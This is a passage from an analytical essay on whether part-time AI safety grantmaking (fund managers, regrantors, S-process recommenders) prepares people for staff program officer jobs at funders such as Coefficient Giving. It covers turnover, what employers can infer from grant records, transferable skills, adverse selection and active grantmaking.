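Muehlhauser was correcting Hazell, who had said the field needed relatively senior people with perhaps six or more years of work experience. Hazell's own career is evidence against that, since his first full-time AI safety job after graduate school was at Coefficient Giving. But Muehlhauser conceded that he can hire only so many early-career people before he needs more experienced people to manage them, and that some of his specialist jobs do require years of work. A part-time grantmaking record might matter more for such roles, though no public case shows this.

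### Moves in the other direction

People also leave staff grantmaking for research, and funders sometimes want them back part-time. Matt Putz, formerly a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, now leads human data work at METR. In 2026 Manifund listed him among the people it wanted as regrantors, each of whom would get $50,000 to give away if Manifund could raise $2 million. Manifund may not have asked him yet, let alone appointed him.

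The same list includes Catherine Olsson, now on Anthropic's technical staff. According to the recruitment post *New roles on my team*, she had joined Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety team by around 2019. Ajeya Cotra led that program in 2024 and has since moved into research on the risk of losing control of advanced AI, according to METR's page on her. Including Zhang, four people are known to have left staff grantmaking for research or technical work, the same number as made the opposite move in the first table. Nobody has counted either group systematically, but since people move in both directions, it would be wrong to treat part-time grantmaking as a junior stage that leads to a staff job.

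Parikh moved from full-time to part-time grantmaking. He was the only full-time employee of EA Funds in 2023, and in 2026 he became one of the first evaluators at Lightcone Commons.

Aidan O'Gara was already making grants at Longview when Manifund gave him a budget in 2025. Manifund mostly avoided inviting professional grantmakers then, reasoning that they could already get money to projects they liked. It made an exception for O'Gara because Longview rarely considered grants below $200,000, and because he could use the budget for projects that Longview might not want to endorse publicly. By 2026 Manifund was keen to invite staff from Coefficient Giving, Longview and Macroscopic Ventures. These people already have staff jobs, and part-time grantmaking gives them more freedom in what they fund.

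### Why most part-time grantmakers keep their main job

The simplest reason part-time grantmakers don't make the move is that they think their main job matters more. Bergal reported heavy turnover at the Long-Term Future Fund, generally because managers wanted to put their other work first. Wage, Toner, Gleave, Hubinger and Kagan all left while she was there. Matthew Fallshaw, an earlier manager, left because his other commitments had grown and the fund had taken more of his time than he expected, according to a colleague. People who find that a few hours of grantmaking a week interferes too much with their main job are unlikely to want to do it full-time.

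Bergal partly agreed with them. She wasn't convinced that people doing good research or running good projects should take on fund work, and thought her doubts had made her worse at recruiting them. She had particular trouble finding managers who knew technical alignment research, the field where a fund most needs expert judgement and where experts have the most attractive alternatives.

Manifund told donors that good program officers are hard to find because anyone with the right knowledge could be doing the work directly. It built regranting around this problem, offering donors a "part-time program officer, as a service". A regrantor would ideally spend at least five hours a month on this and otherwise carry on as before. About half of the 19 regrantors counted here, including Gleave and Hubinger, founded or help to run an organisation. For example, Manifund lists Ryan Kidd as chief executive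 of the research training program MATS and Marius Hobbhahn as chief executive of Apollo Research. The program recruits such people because they won't have to leave their jobs, so it is unlikely to turn many of them into staff program officers.

The staff job might not give regrantors more freedom, since they can already approve grants alone, while a new staff grantmaker has to persuade someone more senior first.

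In a forum reply about the shortage of grantmakers, Oliver Habryka wrote from his own experience of recruiting that very few competent people want to make grants full-time, while lots would be happy to advise grantmakers or do the work for about ten hours a week. He concluded that part-timers are inefficient to hire, because a funder has to spend as long assessing their judgement as it would for a full-time employee but gets only about a quarter of the work, and they tend to quit sooner.

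Habryka added that funders find it hard to offer highly competitive salaries because people around nonprofits are quick to suspect self-dealing. Another participant in the thread guessed that technology companies pay about three times as much as even a well-paying nonprofit. So a researcher at an AI company who took a staff job could face a large pay cut as well as doing less research.

Some reasons concern part-time grantmaking itself rather than the alternatives to it. Bergal thought the Long-Term Future Fund had become less enjoyable, changing from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine" as applications piled up and managers stopped discussing grants. A former manager, who had left to deal with her duties on another board, replied that she had not come back because she had grown sceptical of moving money mainly within existing social circles with little supervision.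 But she wanted the fund to hire more full-time people, with more time and less expertise, so she was objecting to part-time grantmaking as the fund practised it.

Parikh gave several reasons in August 2026 for stepping back, speaking only for himself. He preferred other work, doubted that full-time grantmaking develops deep views, and disliked the legal constraints. Many of the grants that excited him most were legally awkward for CEA, such as grants to individuals, to companies or for work close to politics, and he found himself shaping what he would consider around what CEA could comfortably handle. He called that a reasonable trade for CEA, but one he didn't want to make himself. A large funder's staff presumably face similar constraints.

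Employers' choices matter too, and some part-time grantmakers who never became staff may have been willing but never got an offer. When someone asked why the Long-Term Future Fund didn't recruit regrantors with good records, Parikh replied that it had either failed to attract excellent people or looked for different qualities than the FTX Future Fund and Manifund did, and so ended up with a higher bar. Hiring people he was less excited about had made him warier of candidates close to that bar.

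For years, there were also few job offers. In September 2023, Bergal wrote in Zhang's thread that Cotra was the only person working full-time on technical AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy. One of the fund's managers guessed that the AI governance team had three to six grantmakers and Zabel's community-building team had five or six. Most of the part-timers of 2021 couldn't have moved to teams that small, however keen they were.

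### The case for the staff job

Hazell thinks people in AI safety underrate grantmaking compared with research and policy, though he doesn't claim that everyone should do it. He acknowledges that grantmakers can't go as deep as they might like, that their work is largely invisible, and that saying no to people is hard. When he left Coefficient Giving in early 2026 after two and a half years, he went to work on grantmaking strategy at Astralis, which is some evidence that he believes his own advice.

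That spring, Muehlhauser expected a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. He wrote that when a strong candidate turns down an offer, the team often ends up with one fewer grantmaker rather than a slightly worse one, and the money goes unspent for another year. His teams routinely hired fewer people than planned, and had extended their latest application deadline because too few people applied.

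These figures overstate the job's value. If the money would otherwise wait a year, the extra grantmaker gets it spent a year sooner, which is worth less than the whole sum. If good projects lost a fifth of their value for every year they waited, spending $30 million one year sooner would be worth about $6 million, before counting any improvement in the choice of projects. That's still a lot for one person's work. People who expect extremely capable AI within a few years would expect waiting to lose much more value, and money that arrives too late would be worth nothing.

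Parikh, by contrast, doesn't think "evaluator hours" are the biggest obstacle to spending billions of dollars well. He would rather see the field get better at noticing important considerations that others have missed. Both men had a reason to hold their views, since Muehlhauser was recruiting and Parikh was explaining why he was leaving. But Muehlhauser's team had closed an open call for proposals so that its staff could spend more time finding founders for new projects, and he said he would have preferred to do both. Staff time was clearly limiting what Coefficient Giving could fund, whether or not it was the field's biggest problem.

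Habryka's claim that hardly any qualified people want the job also looks too strong by 2026. Eight of the 24 staff grantmakers counted here joined Coefficient Giving between June 2025 and May 2026. Robertson left a charity she had founded, which had more than twenty people, and Subramani left his own research group, so at least some people with good alternatives will take the job when offered it.

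## What part-time grantmaking tells an employer

Julian Hazell said funders hire grantmakers slowly partly because they have to trust a new hire with large sums before anyone knows how that person's choices will turn out. He pointed out that a research organisation can review a new researcher's work before releasing it, but a bad grant does more damage, and a busy manager can't quickly check the judgement behind it. He thought this caution was reasonable, though Coefficient Giving had probably hired too slowly in the past.

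80,000 Hours, a careers organisation funded largely by Coefficient Giving, also says in its guide *Grantmaking for AI safety* that high standards of trust make even junior jobs hard to get. It adds that grantmakers struggle to build a portfolio because they do much of their work in private.

Coefficient Giving has also cut back its checks on each grant. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. It approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. Fewer people now have a chance to catch an investigator's mistakes, so it matters more whom the funder hires.

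Part-time grantmaking could serve as a trial period, in which employer and worker both learn from real work whether a longer job would suit. A later employer wouldn't have to pay for the trial. Habryka complained that part-timers take as long to assess as full-time staff, but the fund that appoints them does that work. The fund also sees most of the evidence, though, and the later employer may see very little of it.

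### Written reasoning

A part-time grantmaker's writing is the earliest evidence an employer can use. The case for a grant is ready around the time of the decision, so the employer can judge the argument without waiting years to see whether the project succeeds.

The Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 report has good examples, signed by the managers who wrote them. Adam Gleave explained a grant of $41,869 to make a PhD student more productive, partly by paying for things like a cleaning service. He guessed that $20,000 a year would buy 2 to 8 extra hours of productive work a week, at $50 to $200 per hour. He would be very excited to buy a typical junior AI safety researcher's time at $50 an hour, would still weakly favour it at $100, and would lean against it at $200. He said these limits could easily be four times higher or lower for a particular person.

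An employer who disagreed with Gleave could see which number to dispute. In another writeup, he admitted that he didn't know enough about distributed computing to judge an applicant's earlier papers, so he relied mainly on the applicant's recent writing about AI. Admissions like this help an employer because a manager who has to approve a grant quickly needs to know which parts of the case are weak.

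But the reports covered only grants the fund had made, and it rejected most applications. If a grantmaker turned down the best project of the year, there would be no public record of the mistake. The fund also showed each report to the grantee before publishing it, which gave managers a reason to soften their criticism. And some people can write a convincing case for a bad grant, especially if the reader doesn't know the field.

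Recommenders for the Survival and Flourishing Fund now also get AI suggestions for improving their notes, according to a comment on the Lightcone Commons announcement by someone involved in running the fund's rounds. The suggestions follow a checklist of seven features shared by the most useful past notes. A recommender's notes may therefore be tidy partly because of the checklist.

How much a part-time grantmaker has published depends on where and when they served. Bergal stopped requiring detailed reports at the Long-Term Future Fund because the managers were overwhelmed with applications. She hoped the managers would keep publishing on their own, but later thought it obvious that they wouldn't without her encouragement. Manifund's regrantors still explain their grants in public. Evaluators at Lightcone Commons choose who can read their evaluations, so an employer who isn't on the platform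 may see none of them.

### Reliability

A fund's chair can tell within weeks whether a new manager answers applicants on time, but outsiders mostly can't. Bergal published response times for the Long-Term Future Fund as a whole, with a median of 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023 and an average of 54 days across the fund's history, but these figures don't show how quickly individual managers respond.

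She blamed the setup for much of the delay. She wrote that even very conscientious people find it hard to juggle a fund and a main job, and that without a formal manager nobody could count on them to work regular hours or keep track of deadlines. She included herself in this. The switch from three rounds a year to rolling applications made the problem worse, because managers could no longer set aside a few busy weeks and then forget about the fund. The aftermath of FTX's collapse overwhelmed at least one of them.

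A missed deadline at a part-time fund is weak evidence against a candidate, who might be prompt if grantmaking were their full-time job. A good record is more informative, because someone who answered applicants on time while also running an organisation will probably do so when grantmaking is their only job.

### Colleagues' opinions

Colleagues who argue over applications with a part-time grantmaker learn how that person thinks, including about grants the person wanted to reject. After one or two grant rounds, they can form an opinion of the grantmaker's thinking, and an employer can ask them for it.

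In the May 2021 round, the Long-Term Future Fund's managers scored one another's proposals. Four of the six gave the top score to a $35,000 grant for the independent researcher John Wentworth, one scored it lower, and one gave no score. The other managers could have asked the dissenter why. They could also see how people handled conflicts of interest. Evan Hubinger, for example, did not vote on a researcher he was working with.

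Colleagues are much better referees than grantees, who may want another grant. 80,000 Hours quotes one grantmaker who found praise hard to believe because so much of it might be a response to their power over money. But colleagues can also be wrong about each other. People tend to think well of those who share their view of the field, and committee members who chose one another probably share many views.

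### The Long-Term Future Fund as a trial

By 2023, colleagues at the Long-Term Future Fund had much less to judge one another by. A manager working 3 to 10 hours a week put in 78 to 260 hours over six months, or roughly two to six and a half weeks of full-time work. That might be enough for a trial under close observation, but by default only one manager investigated each application, and someone else, often Bergal, gave it a second look. Working in what Bergal described as a "solitary grantmaking machine" also made it harder for managers to vouch for one another.

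Bergal herself was better informed. She spent more time on an application when its main evaluator was new to the fund, so she saw the most of the managers whom a future employer would know least about. The fund was most likely to work as a trial for Open Philanthropy between 2021 and 2023, when Bergal, who was on Open Philanthropy's staff, was checking new managers' work. Yet none of the managers who served under her is known to have moved there.

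They may have preferred their main jobs. Bergal also had little time to watch anyone, because about 17 applications a week were coming in by the end. A former manager commented that the fund gave its managers little training or guidance but a fair amount of power, which is nearly the opposite of what a good trial needs.

The guest managers of 2021 worked in conditions closer to a real trial. The Long-Term Future Fund described them as temporary managers "under close supervision", and the first round had one regular manager for each guest. The published report doesn't explain what the supervision involved, but a regular manager could plausibly have followed one guest's reasoning in some detail. Hubinger was a guest in that round and later became a permanent manager, so the system worked as a trial at least once, though for a longer stint at the same fund.

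A reference for a guest manager from 2021 is probably worth more than one for a regular manager from 2023, even though the regular manager had the more senior position.

### The weight donors give an evaluator

In the S-process, a donor decides how much money each recommender allocates in the simulation. These amounts look like ideal evidence for an employer, since a donor with millions of dollars at stake has compared several grantmakers and quantified how much to trust each one. They are also available within months.

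Hardly anyone outside the process sees individual recommenders' numbers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) breaks down each organisation's money by track but doesn't give totals for individual recommenders. Only six of the twelve recommenders let the fund name them, so an employer might not even know that a candidate had been one.

The weights would be hard to interpret anyway. In 2024 the six people on the main track directed an average of about $2 million, the three on the freedom track about $1.1 million, and the three on the fairness track about $750,000. Jaan Tallinn had set aside different amounts for different kinds of project, so the gaps between tracks presumably don't reflect how skilled he thought the recommenders were. Within a track, he might give a recommender more money because they have good judgement or because they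 agree with him, and an employer with other priorities would care mainly about the judgement.

Speculation grants produce a more direct score. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* (2025) describes about 40 "speculators", who had an average budget of around $500,000 each for early grants. Recommenders in the next round assess what those grants were worth, and the fund adjusts each speculator's budget accordingly. If a speculator is also a recommender, the software excludes their own assessments when it values their grants.

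In the fund's worked example, Alice has $200,000 and spends $50,000 on one grant. By the recommenders' numbers, the grant was worth $33,000, on a scale where the best dollar in the round counts as one dollar. Tallinn chooses to pay out three times the assessed value, so Alice gets back $99,000 and ends up with $249,000. If he had paid out only the assessed value, she would have ended up with $183,000 for the same grant. An employer would therefore have to compare Alice with other speculators in the same round, because her budget could grow just because Tallinn chose a higher multiple.

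Even a fair comparison would only measure how well Alice's choices match the recommenders' opinions a few months later. The fund acknowledges that she can best increase her budget by making grants that recommenders will value in the next round. A speculator who backed something brilliant that the recommenders didn't understand would lose money. The score is therefore much more useful for finding people whose judgement their peers respect than people who see what their peers have missed.

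A prospective employer that joins Lightcone Commons as a funder can see more of a candidate's work directly. Funders can read all the applications and almost all the evaluations before committing money, watch the evaluators debate, and enter their own staff as evaluators. Habryka advises donors who don't already trust an evaluator to spend around ten hours on this. An employer could probably learn more about a candidate from ten hours of watching them argue than from most references. However, evaluators have an incentive to impress funders, because their fee grows with the money they attract.

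Part-time grantmaking may not impress an employer. In the comments on Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who has been a recommender, asked how Coefficient Giving could be so short of grantmakers when the Survival and Flourishing Fund brings in temporary ones who move millions of dollars after a month or two. Muehlhauser replied that Coefficient Giving was happy to fund many of the same organisations, but that he knew specific things that made him pessimistic about some of the others. He wondered whether grantmakers with more time and context would have made the same decisions in those cases. He also expected his new hires to spend most of their time on strategy and active grantmaking, which recommenders rarely do.

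Muehlhauser's verdict on part-time grantmaking is mild, but it comes from someone who hires program officers. He can see private information about grantees that recommenders lack, so he may judge a candidate's past grants on facts the candidate never had. An employer should ask whether a grant was a good choice given what the candidate could have known at the time, which takes more work than checking whether the employer would have made it.

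### Grant outcomes

Employers presumably most want to know whether a candidate's grants did any good. But outcomes take years to appear, and a part-time grantmaker rarely makes enough grants for an employer to learn much from the results.

A made-up example shows how little an employer can learn from a part-time grantmaker's results. Suppose a "hit" is a grant that leads to something important, and two grantmakers make 20 grants each, one with a 10% chance of a hit on each grant and the other with a 5% chance. If each grant succeeds or fails independently, the better grantmaker has a 12% chance (0.9 to the power of 20) of getting no hits, and the worse one has a 36% chance (0.95 to the power of 20).

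Now suppose an employer has one of these two people's records and starts with even odds on which of them it is. If the record has at least one hit, the probability that it belongs to the better grantmaker rises only to 58%, because the worse grantmaker would also get at least one hit 64% of the time. If it has no hits, the probability falls to 25%. Counting the hits helps somewhat:

| Hits in 20 grants | Chance with a 10% hit rate | Chance with a 5% hit rate | Probability that this is the better grantmaker |
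|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 36% | 25% |
| One | 27% | 38% | 42% |
| Two | 29% | 19% | 60% |
| Three or more | 32% | 8% | 81% |

A single hit is slight evidence that the candidate is the weaker grantmaker, since the better one would get two on average. An employer who guessed the better grantmaker whenever there were two or more hits, and the weaker one otherwise, would be right about two-thirds of the time, compared with half for a coin toss. This accuracy assumes a very large difference in skill, with one grantmaker twice as good as the other.

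With 100 grants, the employer could be right roughly five times in six. But the six managers of the Long-Term Future Fund's May 2021 round made 27 grants, an average of 4.5 each. At three rounds a year, a manager would need about a year and a half to reach 20 grants and more than seven years to reach 100. Managers made grants faster after the fund switched to rolling applications, but few stayed long.

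Assuming that grants succeed or fail independently also makes outcomes look more informative than they are. Grantmakers tend to fund several projects that depend on the same idea. If the idea fails, those projects fail together, so an employer may learn no more from 20 grants than from five or six independent ones.

### Timaeus

The research group Timaeus shows how long it can take for a grant to prove successful, and how hard it is to say which grantmaker deserves the credit. Timaeus began as a plan for a six-month project on developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a neural network as it trains. Four regrantors, Evan Hubinger, Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg and Marcus Abramovitch, gave it its first $143,000 in August 2023 (Manifund, 2026).

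Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave Timaeus $455,000 later in 2023, and that Coefficient Giving made two grants, of $2 million and $1.5 million, in 2025. It also reports that Timaeus announced in June 2026 that it was merging into a new organisation, Resolution, to which Coefficient Giving granted $160 million. Coefficient Giving confirms the amount and says this was its largest AI safety grant. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is firm, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the organisation needs.

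At the end of 2023, the only evidence an employer would have had that the four regrantors had chosen well was that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had also funded Timaeus. That wasn't independent confirmation, because public comments by Hubinger and Kidd probably helped Timaeus raise the money, according to Manifund (2025). Stronger evidence took about two years to arrive, and the very large grant took nearly three.

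It's also unclear how much of the $160 million has to do with Timaeus. Resolution lists seven founders, four from Timaeus and three from the UK's AI Security Institute, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient Giving's announcement describes Resolution as a new organisation led by Irving and doesn't mention Timaeus.

Manifund admits that the credit is unclear and gives Timaeus 20% of it, or $32 million. That is 53 times the roughly $600,000 that Timaeus raised in 2023, so Manifund values the regrantors' $143,000 at $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million it had spent on regranting in total. If only the firm $108 million counted, the multiple would be 36. In both cases, four people share any credit for the first grant. Raising a lot of money is also not the same as making AI safer. The later grants show that Coefficient Giving came to share the regrantors' opinion, which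 matters to anyone applying to work there but doesn't prove the opinion right.

Manifund also chose this example with hindsight, while raising money for more regranting. Among dozens of early grants, one or two will later look brilliant even if the grantmakers chose at random.

Credit is easier to assign for a much smaller grant that the regrantor Joel Becker made in October 2023. He gave $7,200 to Rob Long, an expert on AI consciousness, so that Long could spend five weeks on research instead of applying for jobs. Long founded Eleos AI a year later, and it has since raised more than $2 million. Manifund lists Becker as the grant's only regrantor, and he published his reasons for making it, so an employer could judge both his argument and the result. In 2025 Becker joined METR's technical staff. Manifund presents this as an example of regranting leading to a job in AI safety, although the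 job wasn't in grantmaking and METR may have hired him for other reasons.

### What the worker learns

Part-time grantmakers may learn more from the trial than an employer does, at least about whether they would like the job. After a few months, they know how they feel about turning people down, whether they enjoy knowing a little about many projects more than a lot about one, and whether they keep wanting to quit and start a project they think is missing. Several grantmakers 80,000 Hours interviewed found it stressful to notice so many gaps that they could fill only by changing jobs. An employer can't observe any of this directly and may hear only that someone left the fund to concentrate on other work.

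The high turnover at the Long-Term Future Fund looks less like a failure if part-time grantmaking is seen as a test of fit. Some of the managers who left had presumably learned, with little lost, that they preferred research. An employer who hired one of them straight into a staff job might have learned the same thing a year later, after giving them part of a portfolio to run.

Part-time grantmakers learn less about whether they are good at the work, since they have to wait as long as everyone else for the outcomes. They can also be wrong about how much they would enjoy a staff job. Someone who disliked working for the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023 may only have disliked working through a backlog alone in the evenings, whereas a staff grantmaker has a manager, colleagues and the whole working week. A regrantor who loves giving away $50,000 without asking anyone might hate having to get every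 grant approved in a staff job.

Hazell took the job at Coefficient Giving without trying grantmaking part-time first. It was the only AI safety job open to him and he was running out of savings, and he quickly concluded that the work was important. That was a reasonable risk for someone just out of graduate school. Trying grantmaking part-time first makes more sense for an established researcher who would have to leave a good job. Six months at five hours a week would take up about as much time as three weeks of full-time research, and the researcher could return to full-time work in the same job afterward.

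## Which skills carry over to a staff job

Part-time grantmakers get a lot of practice judging proposals and the people who write them. Staff program officers need the same skill, but Coefficient Giving increasingly wants them to create projects that nobody has proposed, which few part-time grantmakers get to do.

Grantmakers distinguish between passive and active grantmaking. Julian Hazell's *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) explains that even passive grantmakers do more than approve or reject applications. They can ask an applicant to expand one part of the budget and shrink another, or suggest a hire the applicant hadn't considered. In active grantmaking, they might write a plan for an organisation that doesn't exist yet and pitch it to possible founders, design a new funding program, or persuade an existing grantee to take on new work. In late 2025, Coefficient Giving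 advertised for a program officer to work on AI companies' safety practices, and told applicants to expect to spend most of their time planning new projects and recruiting people to run them.

The table below compares how often each role practises eight tasks. The evidence on part-time work is thin. For regrantors, most of it comes from Joel Becker's *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*. For fund managers, it comes from Bergal, from Linchuan Zhang's *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (2023), and from the 2023 advertisement *The Long-Term Future Fund is looking for a full-time fund chair*, which lists tasks the part-time managers had no time for. Nobody recorded hours per task, so the marks are rough judgements based on the source named beside each one. A question mark means the answer is implied in the source but not stated.

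| Task | Fund manager | Regrantor | Recommender | Staff program officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging proposals | Often: Bergal | Often: Becker | Often: Muehlhauser | Often: Hazell |
| Judging people | Often: Zhang | Often: Becker | Sometimes?: Mowshowitz | Often: Hazell |
| Negotiating budgets | Unknown | Unknown | Rarely?: Survival and Flourishing Fund | Sometimes: Hazell |
| Setting strategy | Rarely: chair advertisement | Sometimes: Becker | Rarely?: Muehlhauser | Often: Coefficient Giving |
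| Finding founders | Rarely?: chair advertisement | Sometimes: Becker | Rarely: Muehlhauser | Often: Coefficient Giving |
| Persuading senior decision-makers | Sometimes: Bergal | Rarely: Manifund | Sometimes: Survival and Flourishing Fund | Often: Hazell |
| Advising grantees | Rarely: chair advertisement | Unknown | Rarely?: Mowshowitz | Often: Hazell |
| Managing staff | Rarely: chair advertisement | Rarely?: Manifund | Rarely?: Survival and Flourishing Fund | Sometimes: Coefficient Giving |

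Fund managers and regrantors may well have negotiated budgets, but no public account describes them doing so. Recommenders have little to negotiate, because the S-process software calculates the grant amounts.

The marks cover only the grantmaking, and many part-time grantmakers learn the missing skills in their main jobs. Ryan Kidd, for example, manages staff and sets strategy at MATS. The 2025 advertisement also lists technical fluency and credibility with senior people at AI companies, both of which a researcher would gain mostly from research. If a funder hired someone like Kidd, it would be hard to tell how much of his usefulness came from the regranting.

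### Knowing what there is to fund

Bergal gives the clearest first-hand account of something that carried over. Reading the Long-Term Future Fund's open applications showed her the range of work people wanted to do, which helped her at Open Philanthropy. She also says the fund led her to press her team there to make grants faster, simplify its grantmaking process, and look into certain areas sooner.

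Her first claim is plausible because, by her account, no other funder in the field considered all kinds of projects year-round. The second is more surprising because the fund was struggling with delays of its own. She doesn't say which areas she meant or how far her colleagues followed her advice, so her account is evidence of what she argued for, but not of whether Open Philanthropy got faster. She also held both jobs at once, which kept her knowledge of the applicants up to date. Someone who left a fund to join a bigger funder would soon have outdated knowledge of the field.

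When EA Funds introduced guest managers in 2021, Vollmer and Deere wrote that the scheme should help people improve their judgement and grantmaking skills, and give EA Funds a pool of candidates for its own regular positions.

Skills don't always carry over between jobs that look alike, as Becker found when he became a regrantor. He had run a prestigious fellowship program and thought he was good at selecting people, so he expected to choose grantees well using recommendations from his large network. Only one of his eight grants came from asking his network, and one more came from something he already knew privately. He guessed that he'd had too few conversations in person, that his $50,000 budget was too small to attract the best ideas, and that the people he asked weren't in the habit of looking for projects.

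He had too few good candidates to select from, and he didn't conclude that he was bad at selection. The shortage might be less of a problem at a large funder that receives many proposals.

Becker became more careful about his reasons for giving, because a larger budget made him take more seriously what he had treated partly as a hobby. But he thought the social pressures mattered more: he felt responsible for whether projects happened, he didn't want to look foolish in front of his peers, and he had to choose projects that nobody had yet approved of. A staff grantmaker will feel much of this too, but is less likely to look foolish in public when most of the work is private.

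### Asking why other funders passed

Applicants rejected by one funder often apply to another. A funder that can't tell them apart from new applicants will back more weak projects than it expects, a problem known as adverse selection.

Suppose half of all projects deserve funding, and each funder judges 70% of projects correctly, independently of the others. If one funder likes a project and knows nothing else about it, there is a 70% chance that it deserves funding. The chance falls to 50% if another funder has already rejected it, and to 30% if two have. Real funders share information and biases, so a second rejection usually lowers the chance by less than this.

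But the rejection matters less than the reason for it, and Zhang shows how a grantmaker can find that out. His examples come mostly from the Long-Term Future Fund, and he changed or merged some of them to protect applicants. Put together, they suggest five steps:

1. Find out whether anyone has already rejected the project. Applicants don't always mention it, and other funders often don't think to ask. Several donors said they had funded projects because they were confident that the Long-Term Future Fund would do so, only more slowly. In several cases it had already said no.
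2. Ask the other funder why. When Zhang did this about one application, the other grantmaker described serious problems with the project leader's professional competence, in a field where mistakes could do harm. An outsider would rarely learn this from anything public, because funders' reasons may be confidential and take time to write up, and publishing them can lead other funders to copy a subjective decision.
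3. Decide whether the reason applies. The other funder may have made a mistake, or may have turned down a good project because it had different aims.
4. Check the important facts independently. One academic proposed an apparently new line of research in an area that none of the fund's managers knew. Zhang asked around until he found a respected scientist in a neighbouring field, who said it was a common line of inquiry there.
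5. Stop when more checking would cost more than it saves. Zhang had some minor concerns about another applicant and started to investigate, but then learned that a different funder had already paid, apparently without the same checks. He later became fairly sure that none of his concerns had come true, and offers the case as an example of too much caution.

Becker's grantmaking shows why the third step matters. He looked for projects that were too small or too politically awkward for other funders, and he supported two organisations that he believed Open Philanthropy had more or less turned down. If he was right that they were turned down for those reasons, the rejections told him little about the quality of their work.

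Someone from Manifund replied to Zhang that adverse selection is real but probably doesn't deserve much of a funder's effort. They compared two imaginary sets of 100 projects. In the first, one project is worth 1,000 units, four do 100 units of harm each, and the rest do nothing, so funding all of them gains 600. In the second, two projects are worth 1,000 each and three do 1,000 of harm each, so funding all of them loses 1,000. The commenter thought the real world was more like the first set, in which case a funder should worry more about missing the one great project than about avoiding the bad ones.

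Zhang's examples can't settle this, because he picked them for their interest or risk of harm and doesn't say how common they are. But asking another funder for its reasons takes little effort, and the answer can keep a grantmaker from rejecting a good project or funding a bad one.

The habit should carry over almost unchanged, and it may be more useful in the staff job. A $2 million grant to an organisation can do more damage than a $37,000 grant to one person, and colleagues at a large funder may already know why somebody else said no. Staff grantmakers at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, also have to be careful about their own rejections, since smaller funders may treat them as decisive.

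### Active grantmaking

*Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (2026), a post advising a new grantmaker, ranks adverse selection among its three most important points. But it puts finding or creating excellent projects first, and gives a calculation to show why.

The calculation compares each project's value per dollar with the funder's bar. If a grantmaker creates a $1 million project that is ten times as good as the bar, and the money would otherwise have gone to a project just at the bar, the gain is worth $9 million of grants at the bar. That is 18 times the $500,000 gain from correctly approving a $1 million project that is 1.5 times as good as the bar, or correctly rejecting one that is half as good.

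That ratio is per project, though, and a busy grantmaker cares about value per hour. If creating a project takes as long as 18 ordinary decisions, the two kinds of work produce the same value per hour when every attempt succeeds. If half the attempts fail, the ordinary decisions are worth twice as much. According to the post itself, many of its points come from reasoning rather than experience.

Active grantmaking takes longer. Muehlhauser divides his team's work into responding to proposals, renewing and expanding earlier grants, and creating new grantees. He says creating new grantees takes far more staff time per dollar. His team first has to work out what is missing, such as a credible scorecard for AI companies or more specialised auditors. Then it has to find a founder and help them start quickly.

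*What's wrong with grantmaking?* (Kim, 2026) describes one way this can go wrong. A grantmaker persuades someone to apply for money to run a project, realises while evaluating the application that the applicant is the wrong person for it, and has to turn them down after they have done the work. Hazell adds that the active part of his job was often poorly defined, and that it's easy to make no progress without a lot of initiative.

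It's hard to imagine doing much of this in three to ten hours a week. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers didn't even have time to give applicants regular, detailed feedback. The work tests for EA Funds' 2021 appointments asked candidates for active grantmaking ideas, so EA Funds wanted its managers to do some active grantmaking. But only candidates for chair had to write about the fund's strategy, and a growing number of applications later took up much of the managers' time.

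Regrantors have more freedom but less money. Becker prompted three people to ask for funding who otherwise wouldn't have, which is active grantmaking on a small scale. This gave him practice in noticing gaps and approaching people. However, he never heard suggestions that a particular person should start a particular organisation, because that would have cost more than $50,000 and he didn't have the budget to launch anything that large.

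Kim thinks funders should split active grantmaking into separate jobs, so that one person decides what the field needs, another designs the project, and a third finds someone to run it. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, already pays $10,000 for project proposals it publishes, whether or not the writer wants to run the project. A part-time grantmaker who wants to practise designing projects might learn more from writing one of these proposals than from another year of reading applications.

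### The size of the staff job

Muehlhauser estimates that a new grantmaker would move over $30 million in the first year, more than three times what the entire Long-Term Future Fund gave in the year to March 2023. That would mean about 800 grants at the fund's average size, but only about 17 at Coefficient Giving's 2025 average. A former fund manager would therefore make far fewer decisions, with much more money at stake in each.

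The staff job also includes work that isn't grantmaking. Hazell guessed that he spent a third of his time at Coefficient Giving on things like writing strategy memos, hiring, introducing people to each other and advising grantees. He warns that other grantmakers' experience may be very different.

Even grants that look simple can involve a lot of advice. In the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, the regrantor Marcus Abramovitch argued that a funder shouldn't need to review an established organisation like MATS in much depth each time it renews a grant. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker agreed that some renewals are quick, but said that others are a chance to comment on a grantee's plans, help with important hires or encourage something more ambitious. As an example, the grantmaker said that a colleague called Abbey, presumably Abbey Chaver, had worked closely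 with Heron AI Security on a shortlist of urgent information security problems. Chaver's background in product management may be better preparation for advising grantees in this way than reading grant applications.

Fund managers do practise one part of the staff job: making a case to someone who knows less about the project. Hazell says a grant may look obviously good to a person who has spent months on a topic, but not to the senior person who has to approve it. At the Long-Term Future Fund, a manager often had to convince Bergal, who gave many applications a second look. Regrantors can publish their reasons, but they don't need to convince anyone before spending the money.

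### The exchange between Scott Alexander and Luke Muehlhauser

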